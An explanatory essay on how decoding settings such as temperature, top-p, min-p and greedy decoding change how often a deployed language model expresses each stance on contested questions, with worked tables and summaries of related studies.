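# Decoding settings as hidden value choices in deployed language models

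## How a language model picks its words

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Decoding is the separate procedure that turns those probabilities into an answer. It has settings, a handful of numbers that the company running the model can change without changing the model itself. Suppose a hundred people ask the same model whether voting should be compulsory, and each asks for a one-word answer. Under one setting, about fifty get "Yes", thirty get "No", and most of the rest get "Perhaps" or something like it. Under another setting, all hundred get "Yes", even though nobody has retrained the model or instructed it to favour compulsory voting.

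Engineers devised these settings to make text read well. When informed people disagree about a question, the settings can also affect how often the public sees each view. This raises the empirical question of how large the effect is in real models, and the political questions of who should choose the settings and whether they should have to disclose them.

### From scores to probabilities

Models read and write tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so "Unicorn" may begin with the token "Un". Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts a typical vocabulary at somewhere on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, meaning the question plus whatever part of the answer already exists, the model computes one raw score for each token in that vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. They can be any number, positive or negative,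 and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The result is always positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities.

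Decoding then picks one token and adds it to the text. The model computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Aboulalaâ splits each round of decoding into two operations, altering the probabilities and then drawing a token from the result. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into pieces that are each as long as the probability of their token. The token whose piece the dart hits is the next one in the text. The settings resize or remove pieces, while the dart lands at a random point that carries no information about language.

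### Five methods on one table

The table below uses invented figures to show how the common methods apply to the voting question. Six tokens represent the whole vocabulary, with "Tuesday" representing the thousands that would make no sense as an answer. All columns after the raw score are percentages.

| Token | Raw score | Unmodified (T = 1) | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, base 0.1 |
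|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.91 | 50 | 100 | 70.2 | 34.1 | 62.5 | 54.9 | 51.5 |
| No | 3.40 | 30 | 0 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 30.9 |
| Perhaps | 2.40 | 11 | 0 | 3.4 | 16.0 | 0 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| Sometimes | 1.79 | 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 11.8 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Never | 0.69 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable next token, so it involves no random choice. Because it looks only one token ahead, the text it produces is not necessarily the most probable text overall. It should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but according to the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, large hosted systems can still vary because tiny numerical differences between runs sometimes change which of two tokens ranks first, and the texts then diverge.

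**Temperature**, written T, divides every score before the softmax:

probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, so in the table "Yes" rises from 50 to about 70 per cent at T = 0.5. A temperature above 1 flattens it, and "Tuesday" rises from 1 to almost 5 per cent at T = 2. At T = 1 with nothing cut off, the model's own probabilities are unchanged, which is why that column is labelled unmodified. As T falls towards 0, the result approaches greedy decoding. Software cannot divide by zero, so vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, switches to greedy decoding when the temperature is below 0.00001.

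Mistral AI's *Temperature* page shows how the setting affects an answer on a harmless matter of opinion. The company asked its Mistral 7B model to name the best mythical creature in one word. At temperature 0, the model always answers "Dragon". At 0.2, it may instead pick the token "Un", presumably the start of "Unicorn".

Unlike temperature, which never removes a token, however improbable, truncation deletes the less probable tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 1. Common truncation methods differ in where they set the cutoff.

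**Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens. A fixed k is a problem because the number of reasonable tokens varies with the context. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability is on one token, so a k of 40 lets in 39 bad ones. At the start of a story, hundreds of tokens may be reasonable, and the same k excludes most of them.

**Top-p**, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the table, "Yes" and "No" add up to only 80 per cent, so a p of 90 per cent also keeps "Perhaps" and drops every token below it. The set is smaller when one token has most of the probability and larger when the probability is spread over many tokens.

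**Min-p** keeps only tokens that reach a minimum probability. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines this minimum as a chosen base value multiplied by the probability of the most probable token, and recommends a base between 0.05 and 0.1. With a base of 0.1 and a top probability of 50 per cent, the minimum is 5 per cent, which "Sometimes" barely meets. Min-p differs most clearly from top-p at high temperatures. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent as the next word in a sentence attributing rainbows to the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. A temperature of 3 lowers that to 34.4 per cent. Top-p raises it only to 38.2 per cent because it also keeps "water" and "moisture", whereas min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight" and raises "light" to 80.9 per cent.

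Operators often combine these methods, and the order then matters. vLLM first applies any penalties on repeated tokens, then temperature, min-p, and top-k and top-p, and then draws a token. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) documents that when this kind of pipeline uses both top-k and top-p, top-p computes its share within the tokens that top-k kept. The same p can therefore remove more tokens than it would alone. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server*, part of the llama.cpp software that many people use to run models on their own machines, lists the opposite default order, with truncation first and temperature last, though users can change it.

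The order makes no difference for top-k, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Top-p and min-p select tokens by their probabilities, and *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) notes that they keep different tokens depending on whether temperature has already been applied. In the invented table, applying T = 2 and then top-p of 0.9 leaves five tokens, with "Yes" at about 36 per cent. Reversing the steps leaves three, with "Yes" at about 45 per cent. The difference can be much larger with a real vocabulary. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) found that when temperature came first, raising it from T = 1 to T = 2 increased the median number of tokens kept from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p and from 1 to 14 for min-p. When truncation came first, the sets did not grow. Two operators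 who both report "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" may therefore be running quite different procedures.

### Why engineers cut off the tail

In open-ended writing, a good model's most probable text is not necessarily its best. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), an early paper on automatic story writing, tried beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations going at once and retains the most probable. The stories came out short and generic. Fully random sampling let in very unlikely words, a kind of mistake absent from the model's training. The paper instead drew each word from the ten most probable at that step.

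Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied the problem and proposed top-p as the remedy. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They then counted how many ended in a loop, defined as the same phrase repeated at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding looped in 73.66 per cent of cases, compared with 0.36 per cent for top-p at 0.95 and 0.28 per cent for human text. Loops persist because each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again.

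Plain sampling at temperature 1 hardly looped, but it drifted into nonsense, at one point inventing an animal called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive more probability than they should. Even a small tail can cause problems. In Aboulalaâ's example, the tail holds 3 per cent of the probability and the text is 500 tokens long. The chance of drawing at least one tail token is then practically 1, and the model has to continue from that mistake.

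*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why cutting off unlikely tokens works. It proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero, meaning that it could occur in real text. It is less clear how much current models need this protection. GPT-2 is small and old, and according to the Columbia University notes, plain sampling keeps getting better as models and their training data improve.

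All this work was about text quality. Holtzman and colleagues compared machine and human text on predictability, vocabulary, similarity between outputs and repetition, and they asked people how typical the passages seemed. Nguyen and colleagues tested min-p on science questions, school mathematics and creative writing. Neither paper measured which side of an argument the text took, which is understandable because a model must write coherently before its views are worth measuring. But the rationale for truncation is that an improbable token is probably an error. On a contested question, such a token may be the first word of a minority opinion, and a cut-off based on probability alone cannot distinguish that from an error.

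Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the difference either. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave arithmetic problems to Mixtral-8x7B, another Mistral model, and found accuracy between 30.1 and 30.4 per cent at every setting from greedy decoding to temperature 1. This suggests that temperature is harmless for those problems, but arithmetic has one right answer, so the result does not show how a model divides its answers when several are defensible.

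### Stances, and what a setting can change about them

From here on, a contested question means a moral, political or social question on which informed people disagree. A stance is the position an answer takes, regardless of wording, so "No" and "Never" express the same stance on compulsory voting even though they are different tokens. The stance distribution is the share of answers taking each stance when the model answers the same question many times. In the table's unmodified column, it is 50 per cent in favour, 32 per cent against, 17 per cent in between and 1 per cent nonsense.

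It helps to keep apart three things that a setting might change:

- **Which stance is commonest.** None of the five methods alters the ranking of the tokens they keep, and none removes the top one. For a single token the favourite therefore stays the favourite. A stance can take many wordings, so that guarantee does not automatically extend to stances.
- **How often each stance appears.** Greedy decoding leaves "Yes" as the commonest answer in the table, exactly as before, yet its share goes from half to all. A test that recorded only the commonest answer would find no change.
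- **How varied the wording is.** A model might defend compulsory voting in a hundred different phrasings. Measures of textual diversity would rate that output highly, although every answer took the same side.

Most of the argument over decoding as a value choice concerns how the model's probability is divided among possible answers. Someone who asks once gets one answer, and under greedy decoding can't tell that the model's probabilities were split 50 to 32.

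Decoding settings are also easy to confuse with the model's weights and its system prompt, which shape its output in other ways. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. They determine how the model computes scores from text. The system prompt is an instruction, such as to stay neutral on politics, that a deployer (the organisation building a product on the model) places before the user's message. It doesn't change the weights, but it changes the scores because it is part of the text the model reads. Temperature and truncation act only after the model has produced its scores.

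*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, stored the scores from a single pass through the model and then calculated how 29 decoding configurations would affect the candidate answers. The configurations were every combination of seven temperatures and four truncation settings, plus greedy decoding. The calculation did not require running the model again, because the configurations differed only in the arithmetic applied to the stored scores. This method works when the candidate answers are known in advance. In free-running text, a setting that leads to a different token early in an answer gives the model a different text to continue, so all the later scores can change while the weights stay the same.

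## How temperature and truncation change the odds between answers

The arithmetic is easiest to follow when each stance is a single token, as when a model must answer a survey question with an option letter. Suppose A means "in favour", B means "against", and the two letters together have almost all the probability. Prose answers are harder to handle because one stance can be worded in many ways. The percentages in the examples below are invented, but the rules applied to them are exact.

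### Temperature raises the odds to a power

The odds of A over B are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so a 60/40 split means odds of 1.5. Each probability is a softmax fraction, and both fractions have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

odds of A over B at temperature T = exp(score of A ÷ T) ÷ exp(score of B ÷ T)

Dividing an exponent by T has the same effect as raising the whole term to the power 1/T, which gives:

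odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so odds of 1.5 become 2.25. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, so here it is 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69 per cent. At T = 2 the power is one half, so the odds become the square root of 1.5, which is about 1.22 and corresponds to 55 per cent. The table applies the rule to this split and three others.

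| Unmodified (T = 1) | T = 2 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.3 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 50.5/49.5 | 52/48 | 53/47 | 100/0 |
| 60/40 | 55/45 | 69/31 | 79/21 | 100/0 |
| 75/25 | 63/37 | 90/10 | 97.5/2.5 | 100/0 |
| 90/10 | 75/25 | 98.8/1.2 | 99.9/0.1 | 100/0 |

A low temperature has little effect on a near-tie. If the model splits 51/49 between answers A and B, T = 0.3 only shifts the split to 53/47, whereas greedy decoding gives A every time. At 90/10 the two settings are almost the same, because T = 0.3 reduces B from one answer in ten to about one in 1,500. To judge how close an operator's "low temperature" is to greedy decoding, one therefore also needs to know the model's original split.

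With more than two options, the rule holds for each pair separately, and the other options don't affect a pair's odds. An option's share, however, depends on all the options. If three options have shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, at T = 0.5 they become about 46, 36 and 18. The second option's odds against the first have fallen, but its share has risen slightly because it gained more from the third option than it lost to the first. At T = 0.3 the shares are 54, 35 and 11.

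Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, saw the same tendency in a real model. Through OpenAI's API, they asked it to choose between Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies and neither, repeating the question a thousand times at each price they tested. With Pampers at 31 cents and Huggies at 30, temperatures below 1 over-represented Pampers, the more popular brand, and temperatures above 1 evened out the shares. They warn other researchers that temperature, which people use to control randomness, may also bias the average response.

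### What greedy decoding throws away

In the example with 40, 35 and 25 per cent, greedy decoding gives the first option every time, even though 60 per cent of the unmodified answers would have taken another position. The share an option needs to be chosen shrinks as options are added, and with five options 21 per cent can be enough.

Greedy decoding can also magnify small changes in a model's probabilities and hide large ones. In another of Sun and Zhang's examples, Pampers becomes cheaper and the model's probability of choosing it rises from 49 to 51 per cent. Under greedy decoding, every answer switches from Huggies to Pampers. If the probability had instead risen from 1 to 49 per cent, no answer would have changed. On a contested question, a model update could likewise shift the probabilities by two points and reverse the answer every user reads, or shift them by 48 points without any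 user noticing.

*TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on models that grade text, describes taking the top score as a many-to-one function, which loses information because it maps quite different distributions to the same output. Work on grading also gives some evidence that the discarded probabilities carry information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models judge pairs of responses and checked the results against human preferences. The average of all possible judgments, weighted by probability, was more accurate than the greedy judgment in 92 of 120 cases. When OpenAI's GPT-4o scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, its greedy scores tied in 17 per cent of pairs. On those pairs, the weighted average agreed with the human preference 72 per cent of the time.

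*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found something similar by sampling several scores and averaging them. The averages correlated better with human judges than greedy scores did for every grading model tested, in one case 0.666 against 0.635. Contested questions have no standard comparable to human ratings of text quality, so these results can't show that sampling gives better answers on politics. They do count against treating everything below the top answer as noise.

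### Truncation is a cliff

Whereas temperature changes all the odds, truncation leaves those between the surviving options exactly as they were and reduces the others to zero.

With top-p at 0.9, a difference of three percentage points in the model's probabilities can eliminate an answer. If the model gives A 92 per cent and B 8 per cent, A alone reaches the 90 per cent threshold, so top-p removes B. If the split is 89/11, A falls short, so top-p keeps both and B still makes up 11 per cent of the answers.

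Min-p also has a sharp cutoff. It deletes an option when the odds of the leading option over it exceed 1 divided by the base value, which is 10 to 1 for a base of 0.1 and 20 to 1 for a base of 0.05. The odds in a 92/8 split are 11.5 to 1, so min-p deletes B at a base of 0.1 and keeps it at 0.05. Both values are within the range that Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Top-k keeps the k most probable options, however close the probabilities are. With k at 40 it would keep every letter in an ordinary survey question, but with k at 2 it would delete one of three options even if their probabilities were 34, 33 and 33 per cent.

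Researchers criticised top-p's sharp cutoff for harming text quality well before anyone raised its effect on the opinions a model expresses. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) pointed out that top-p can remove a word with a probability as high as 1 − p because the probabilities of other words already add up to p. For example, when a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96 per cent, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation.

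Hewitt and colleagues treat a model's probabilities as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a thin, nearly even layer over the whole vocabulary, which training adds in case unexpected tokens appear. Spread over some 50,000 tokens, that layer can't give any one of them several per cent, so a token with 4 per cent, let alone 8, must be a real continuation. They acknowledge that this picture is idealised. If it is roughly right, though, the usual justification for truncation, that it removes errors, does not apply to deleting B in a 92/8 split.

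"Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing" proposes eta-sampling, which deletes a token only if its probability is below both a fixed floor and a second floor that depends on how spread out the distribution is. At 8 per cent, B is kept because it is far above the paper's illustrative fixed floor of about 0.0009, or 0.09 per cent.

### When both settings apply

Temperature and top-p together can remove an answer that neither would remove alone. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 55, 30 and 15 per cent. A top-p of 0.9 alone keeps all three, because the first two total only 85 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 alone also keeps all three, but changes their probabilities to about 73, 22 and 5 per cent. If top-p is applied after temperature, the first two answers total about 95 per cent, so the third is removed.

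| Settings | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| T = 0.5, no truncation | 72.9 | 21.7 | 5.4 |
| T = 0.5, then top-p 0.9 | 77.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9, then T = 0.5 | 72.9 | 21.7 | 5.4 |

At T = 1 the first two options add up to 85 per cent, so top-p keeps the third to reach 90. At T = 0.5 the first two add up to almost 95 per cent, so top-p removes the third. The change happens between T = 0.75, where the third option has 10.9 per cent and is kept, and T = 0.7, where it has 9.9 per cent and is removed. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* puts the typical defaults between 0.6 and 1.0, so the cutoff in this example lies within the ordinary range.

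Raising the temperature can also restore an answer that top-p had removed. In the 92/8 split, top-p at 0.9 removes B at T = 1. Once the temperature rises above about 1.11, A's share drops below 90 per cent and B returns. At T = 1.2, B makes up almost 12 per cent of the answers. An operator who raised the temperature slightly might expect a slight change but would see a new answer appear.

All this assumes that the software applies temperature before truncation. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* lists vLLM, HuggingFace's library and the serving program SGLang as using that order by default. llama.cpp truncates first by default, so the third option keeps its 5.4 per cent at T = 0.5, and B in the 92/8 split stays deleted however high the temperature is set. These differences barely show up in accuracy tests. In *Temperature Fragility*, reversing the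 order changed accuracy by at most 4 points on models run at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

For high temperatures, *Long-Context Generation* favours top-nσ, which keeps the tokens whose raw scores lie within n standard deviations of the top score. Temperature divides both the standard deviation and the gaps between scores by the same number, so it does not change which tokens are kept. At T = 2, coding agents using top-nσ fixed between 46 and 62 per cent of a set of software issues, while those using top-p fixed none. But top-nσ kept a median of one token per step, so at least half the steps involved no random choice.

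The same property means that temperature doesn't change which opinions top-nσ removes. If the standard deviation of the scores were 2 and n were 1, top-nσ would remove any option that the top option beat by more than about 7.4 to 1 (e squared), and no temperature would bring it back.

### When the answers have an order

Many opinion surveys use a numerical scale, such as 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and temperature can change a model's average answer. Suppose a model's probabilities rise steadily from 10 per cent on answer 1 to 30 per cent on answer 5.

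| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 3.5 | 1.32 |
| T = 0.5 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 27.8 | 40.0 | 3.9 | 1.17 |
| T = 2 | 14.4 | 17.6 | 20.3 | 22.7 | 24.9 | 3.3 | 1.38 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature moves the mean towards the most likely answer, which here is at the end of the scale. Raising it moves the mean towards the midpoint, because at a very high temperature all five answers become equally likely and their mean is 3. A mildly favourable distribution can therefore look almost neutral or completely one-sided depending on the temperature, which most people would describe as controlling creativity. Truncation also moves the mean. At T = 1, a top-p of 0.8 removes answer 1 and raises the mean to about 3.8.

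How far decoding settings shift the mean answer depends on the shape of the distribution. If the probabilities are symmetrical, say 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent for answers 1 to 5, temperature changes the spread but leaves the mean at 3. Greedy decoding distorts polarised distributions most. With 40 per cent on answer 1, 45 per cent on answer 5 and 5 per cent on each of the others, the mean is 3.1, but the greedy answer is 5.

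Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, measured how this affects predictions about real people. They used models from five families, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini, to predict how people in ten countries had answered the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. Its questions include whether children suffer when a mother works for pay and whether incomes should be more equal. In their main method, each prompt described one survey respondent's values, and the model answered as that person. The researchers read the model's probabilities for the permitted answers directly and averaged them over many personas.

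They calculated the expected response, which is the mean in the table above, by multiplying each answer's number by its probability and adding the results. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and actual national means, as a fraction of the scale's range. Lowering the temperature below 1 increased the error with every prompting method they tried, including prompts that named only a country or gave no background.

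Studies of this kind often use a low temperature. In *Simulating Public Opinion*, Miranda and Balbi (2025) simulated Americans' answers on gun regulation, refugees and other political topics with the temperature fixed at 0.3, to reduce randomness and get the most probable answer for each persona. By the odds rule, a thousand personas with 60/40 odds between two answers would then give the likelier one about 794 times instead of 600. The simulation still matched the overall distribution of opinion better than a standard statistical classifier on six of ten topics. On the World Values Survey questions, however, Abels and colleagues found that 0.3 did worse than the default of 1, which counts against the practice.

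*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a less political subject. It trained small models to answer personality questionnaires on five-point scales and generated answers at nine temperatures from 0.4 to 1.2. At low temperatures, the models' answers varied less than human answers do. Temperatures between 1.12 and 1.20 gave, on average, the closest match to the human means and spreads. In three of the four combinations of model and questionnaire, the best temperature was 1.2, the highest tested, so the true optimum may be higher.

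In contrast to these results, changing the temperature in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) moved the average of simulated survey indices by only about 0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Individual simulated respondents changed their answers considerably more than that, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The models may also have put nearly all their probability on one answer, leaving little for temperature to redistribute. The odds rule determines how far a given distribution will move, but not which distributions real models have.

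### Changing the spread and keeping the mean

Even at T = 1, Abels and colleagues found that model answers varied much less than human ones. The obvious fix is to raise the temperature, but on a lopsided scale that drags the mean towards the middle. Their correction, mean-preserving exponential tilting, keeps the usual power of 1/T and adds a second factor:

new probability of answer k ∝ (old probability of answer k)^(1/T) × exp(β × the number of answer k)

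The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. The factor with β tilts the distribution towards high answers if β is positive and low answers if it is negative. A computer searches for the one value of β that restores the mean from before the temperature change. The result is the distribution with that mean that is closest to the temperature-scaled one in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference.

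A model that strongly favours answer 4 shows the correction at work:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 60 | 20 | 3.94 | 0.77 |
| T = 2 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 20.3 | 40.6 | 23.4 | 3.66 | 1.10 |
| T = 2 with tilting (β ≈ 0.25) | 2.6 | 6.7 | 16.6 | 42.6 | 31.6 | 3.94 | 0.99 |

Tilting restores the mean and keeps most of the extra spread, partly by raising answer 5 from 20 to almost 32 per cent. The individual shares therefore differ from the model's own probabilities. The tilt undoes nearly all of the flattening when probabilities climb as steadily as in the earlier example, where they rise from 10 to 30 per cent. There, the same correction at T = 2 would widen the standard deviation only from 1.32 to 1.34.

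Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question by fitting it to human answers on all the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones, and the error in the mean stayed the same by construction. This works because a survey provides a human spread to match. Someone setting a chatbot's temperature would first have to decide which population's spread its answers should match, if any.

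The correction also requires each answer to have a meaningful number. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an earlier comparison of models with American opinion polls, had to assign these numbers by hand, placing "neither good nor bad" at 1.5, for example, halfway between "very good" at 1 and "very bad" at 2. Different spacing would change the mean that the correction preserves. Options with no natural order, such as three rival policies, have no mean. With only two options, the mean determines the split, so tilting returns a 60/40 question to 60/40 at any temperature.

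## Why settings on words do not act evenly on stances

The calculations so far gave each stance a single token. In prose, a model can express the same stance in thousands of different texts. The stance's share is the total probability of all those texts, but temperature and truncation act on one token at a time, not on that total. A setting's effect on a stance therefore depends partly on how many wordings the stance has and where in the text those wordings diverge.

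### Two ways to word a majority

Suppose a model opposes compulsory voting (stance A) in 40 per cent of its unmodified answers and supports it (stance B) in the other 60 per cent. For simplicity, suppose also that stance A always has the same text, which opens with "No", and that stance B has three versions, each making up 20 per cent of all answers.

In the first case, B's versions open with three different words: "Yes", "Certainly" and "Absolutely". Greedy decoding compares opening words at 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent and always picks "No", so every user reads the minority stance. Lowering the temperature has the same effect more gradually. The odds of "No" over any one of the other openings are 2 to 1, and temperature raises them to the power 1/T as before, but "No" has three such rivals:

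odds of A over B at temperature T = 2^(1/T) ÷ 3

A becomes the commoner stance once 2^(1/T) exceeds 3, which happens below a temperature of about 0.63.

In the second case, all three versions of B open with "Yes" and diverge only at the next word ("Yes, because", "Yes, provided", "Yes, although"). At the first step, "No" now has a probability of 40 per cent and "Yes" has 60, so greedy decoding always gives B, and a low temperature also favours B. Yet the "No" text is still the most probable text, since no version of B has more than 20 per cent.

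| Setting | First case, A/B | Second case, A/B |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 32/68 | 45/55 |
| T = 1 | 40/60 | 40/60 |
| T = 0.7 | 47/53 | 36/64 |
| T = 0.5 | 57/43 | 31/69 |
| T = 0.3 | 77/23 | 21/79 |
| Greedy | 100/0 | 0/100 |

Someone who counted stances at T = 1 could not tell these two models apart, so they could not predict which way a lower temperature would shift each model's stances.

Truncation has the same weakness. With top-k at 2, the first model keeps "No" and one of B's openings, and A rises to 67 per cent. The second model keeps both openings, then drops one of the three continuations of "Yes", and B stays at 60. Min-p can shift the split further. If B's 60 per cent were split across twenty openings of 3 per cent each, a base of 0.1 would set the minimum at 4 per cent and delete all twenty, so A, the minority stance, would get every answer. Top-p at 0.9 would keep seventeen of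 the twenty and raise A only to 44 per cent.

*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) describes a further effect of working token by token. When top-k drops one continuation of "Yes" in the second case, the software rescales at that step, so the remaining two rise from 20 to 30 per cent each. Rescaling once over whole texts would keep their original odds against "No", and the stances would split 50/50. The paper treats step-by-step rescaling as a distortion in addition to the cut itself. Whether that distortion is harmful for stances is less clear, because here it happens to preserve B's share.

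Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the underlying problem in *Surface Form Competition*, a study of multiple-choice tests. One question asked what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and offered "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model gives much of the probability for the right idea to "Bathtub", which is not on the list, leaving less for "Whirlpool bath". Picking the most probable option therefore favours answers with fewer paraphrases. Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in, so that a rare phrase is not rejected merely because it is rare. This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent on the test that included this question, but on some other tests it did worse than the raw probabilities.

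A follow-up paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), shows that the competition can't change which option ranks first if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. If two option letters have 55 and 38 per cent, the remaining 7 per cent cannot reverse their order. A request for a paragraph has no list of options, and nearly all the probability is on strings that nobody wrote down in advance.

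Sampling at T = 1 avoids the problem, because the probability of a stance is then the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. Some evidence suggests that these sums are meaningful. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models (models before post-training) are well calibrated by meaning on open-ended questions. Roughly, if 70 per cent of a model's sampled answers express the same idea, however worded, that idea is right about 70 per cent of the time. Those questions had right answers, so the result doesn't show that a model's split on compulsory voting is correct.

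Greedy decoding also sometimes misses a real model's most common answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write an answer, then went back to each token, tried probable alternatives and let the model finish many times from each. For one factual question with a greedy starting text, the most common outcome was the correct name, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which the outcomes switched abruptly to the wrong name, Mia Sara. Some tokens that changed an outcome were as minor as a punctuation mark. The tasks were standard evaluation tests, so it remains unclear how often a greedy answer differs from the most common stance on political questions.

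### Sharpening words or whole answers

It would be natural to assume that a temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each complete answer, just as it squares the probability of each token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception and prove it false. They propose power sampling, which does raise the probability of whole texts to a power α. For a given opening word, the two procedures compute different weights:

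token temperature, with T = 1/α: weight = (sum of the probabilities of all texts with that opening)^α

power sampling: weight = sum of (the probability of each text with that opening)^α

In the second case above, with α = 2, token temperature gives "No" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "Yes" a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so B gets 69 per cent of the answers. Power sampling also gives "No" 0.16, but "Yes" gets 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so B falls to 43 per cent. *Power-SMC* (2026), which proposes a faster version of power sampling, traces the difference to normalisation. Temperature rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 at every token, while power sampling rescales them once, over complete texts.

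A third option is to sharpen the stances themselves, which would give B 69 per cent in both cases, but someone would first have to sort texts into stances. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used a similar method for questions with definite answers, sampling several lines of reasoning and returning the answer that most of them reached. With enough samples, this would return B in both cases. That would fix the problem of split wordings, but the stance with 40 per cent would still disappear.

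Karan and Du wanted better answers in mathematics, science and coding. Their sampler repeatedly picks a random point in a text, rewrites everything after it, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that with realistic amounts of computing, this sampler and its successors don't reach their target distribution. In effect they keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest, and changing α makes little difference. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 parallel candidates, the final texts had only six distinct beginnings.

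Neither study tested contested questions. If a provider did use such a sampler on them, the arithmetic suggests that stances with stock wording would appear more often. A slogan, or a standard disclaimer about strong arguments on both sides, may have most of its probability on a few texts, while a position that people defend in many different ways has its probability spread thinly, even if its total is larger.

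### Reasoning adds branches

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and each line of reasoning is another route to a stance. Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, formalise this as a sum over everything the model might write before the answer:

probability of a stance = sum over all reasoning texts of (probability of the reasoning × probability of the stance after that reasoning)

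Suppose the model's reasoning on compulsory voting starts from individual liberty 55 per cent of the time and from civic duty 45 per cent of the time. It opposes compulsory voting in 60 per cent of the answers that start from liberty and supports it in 90 per cent of those that start from duty. Total support is therefore 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.9, or 62.5 per cent. Greedy decoding picks the most likely option at each step, so it always starts from liberty and then opposes compulsory voting, even though nearly two-thirds of the unmodified answers support it. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 reduces support to 58 per cent. At T = 0.3 support is 47 per cent, so opposition is now the more common stance.

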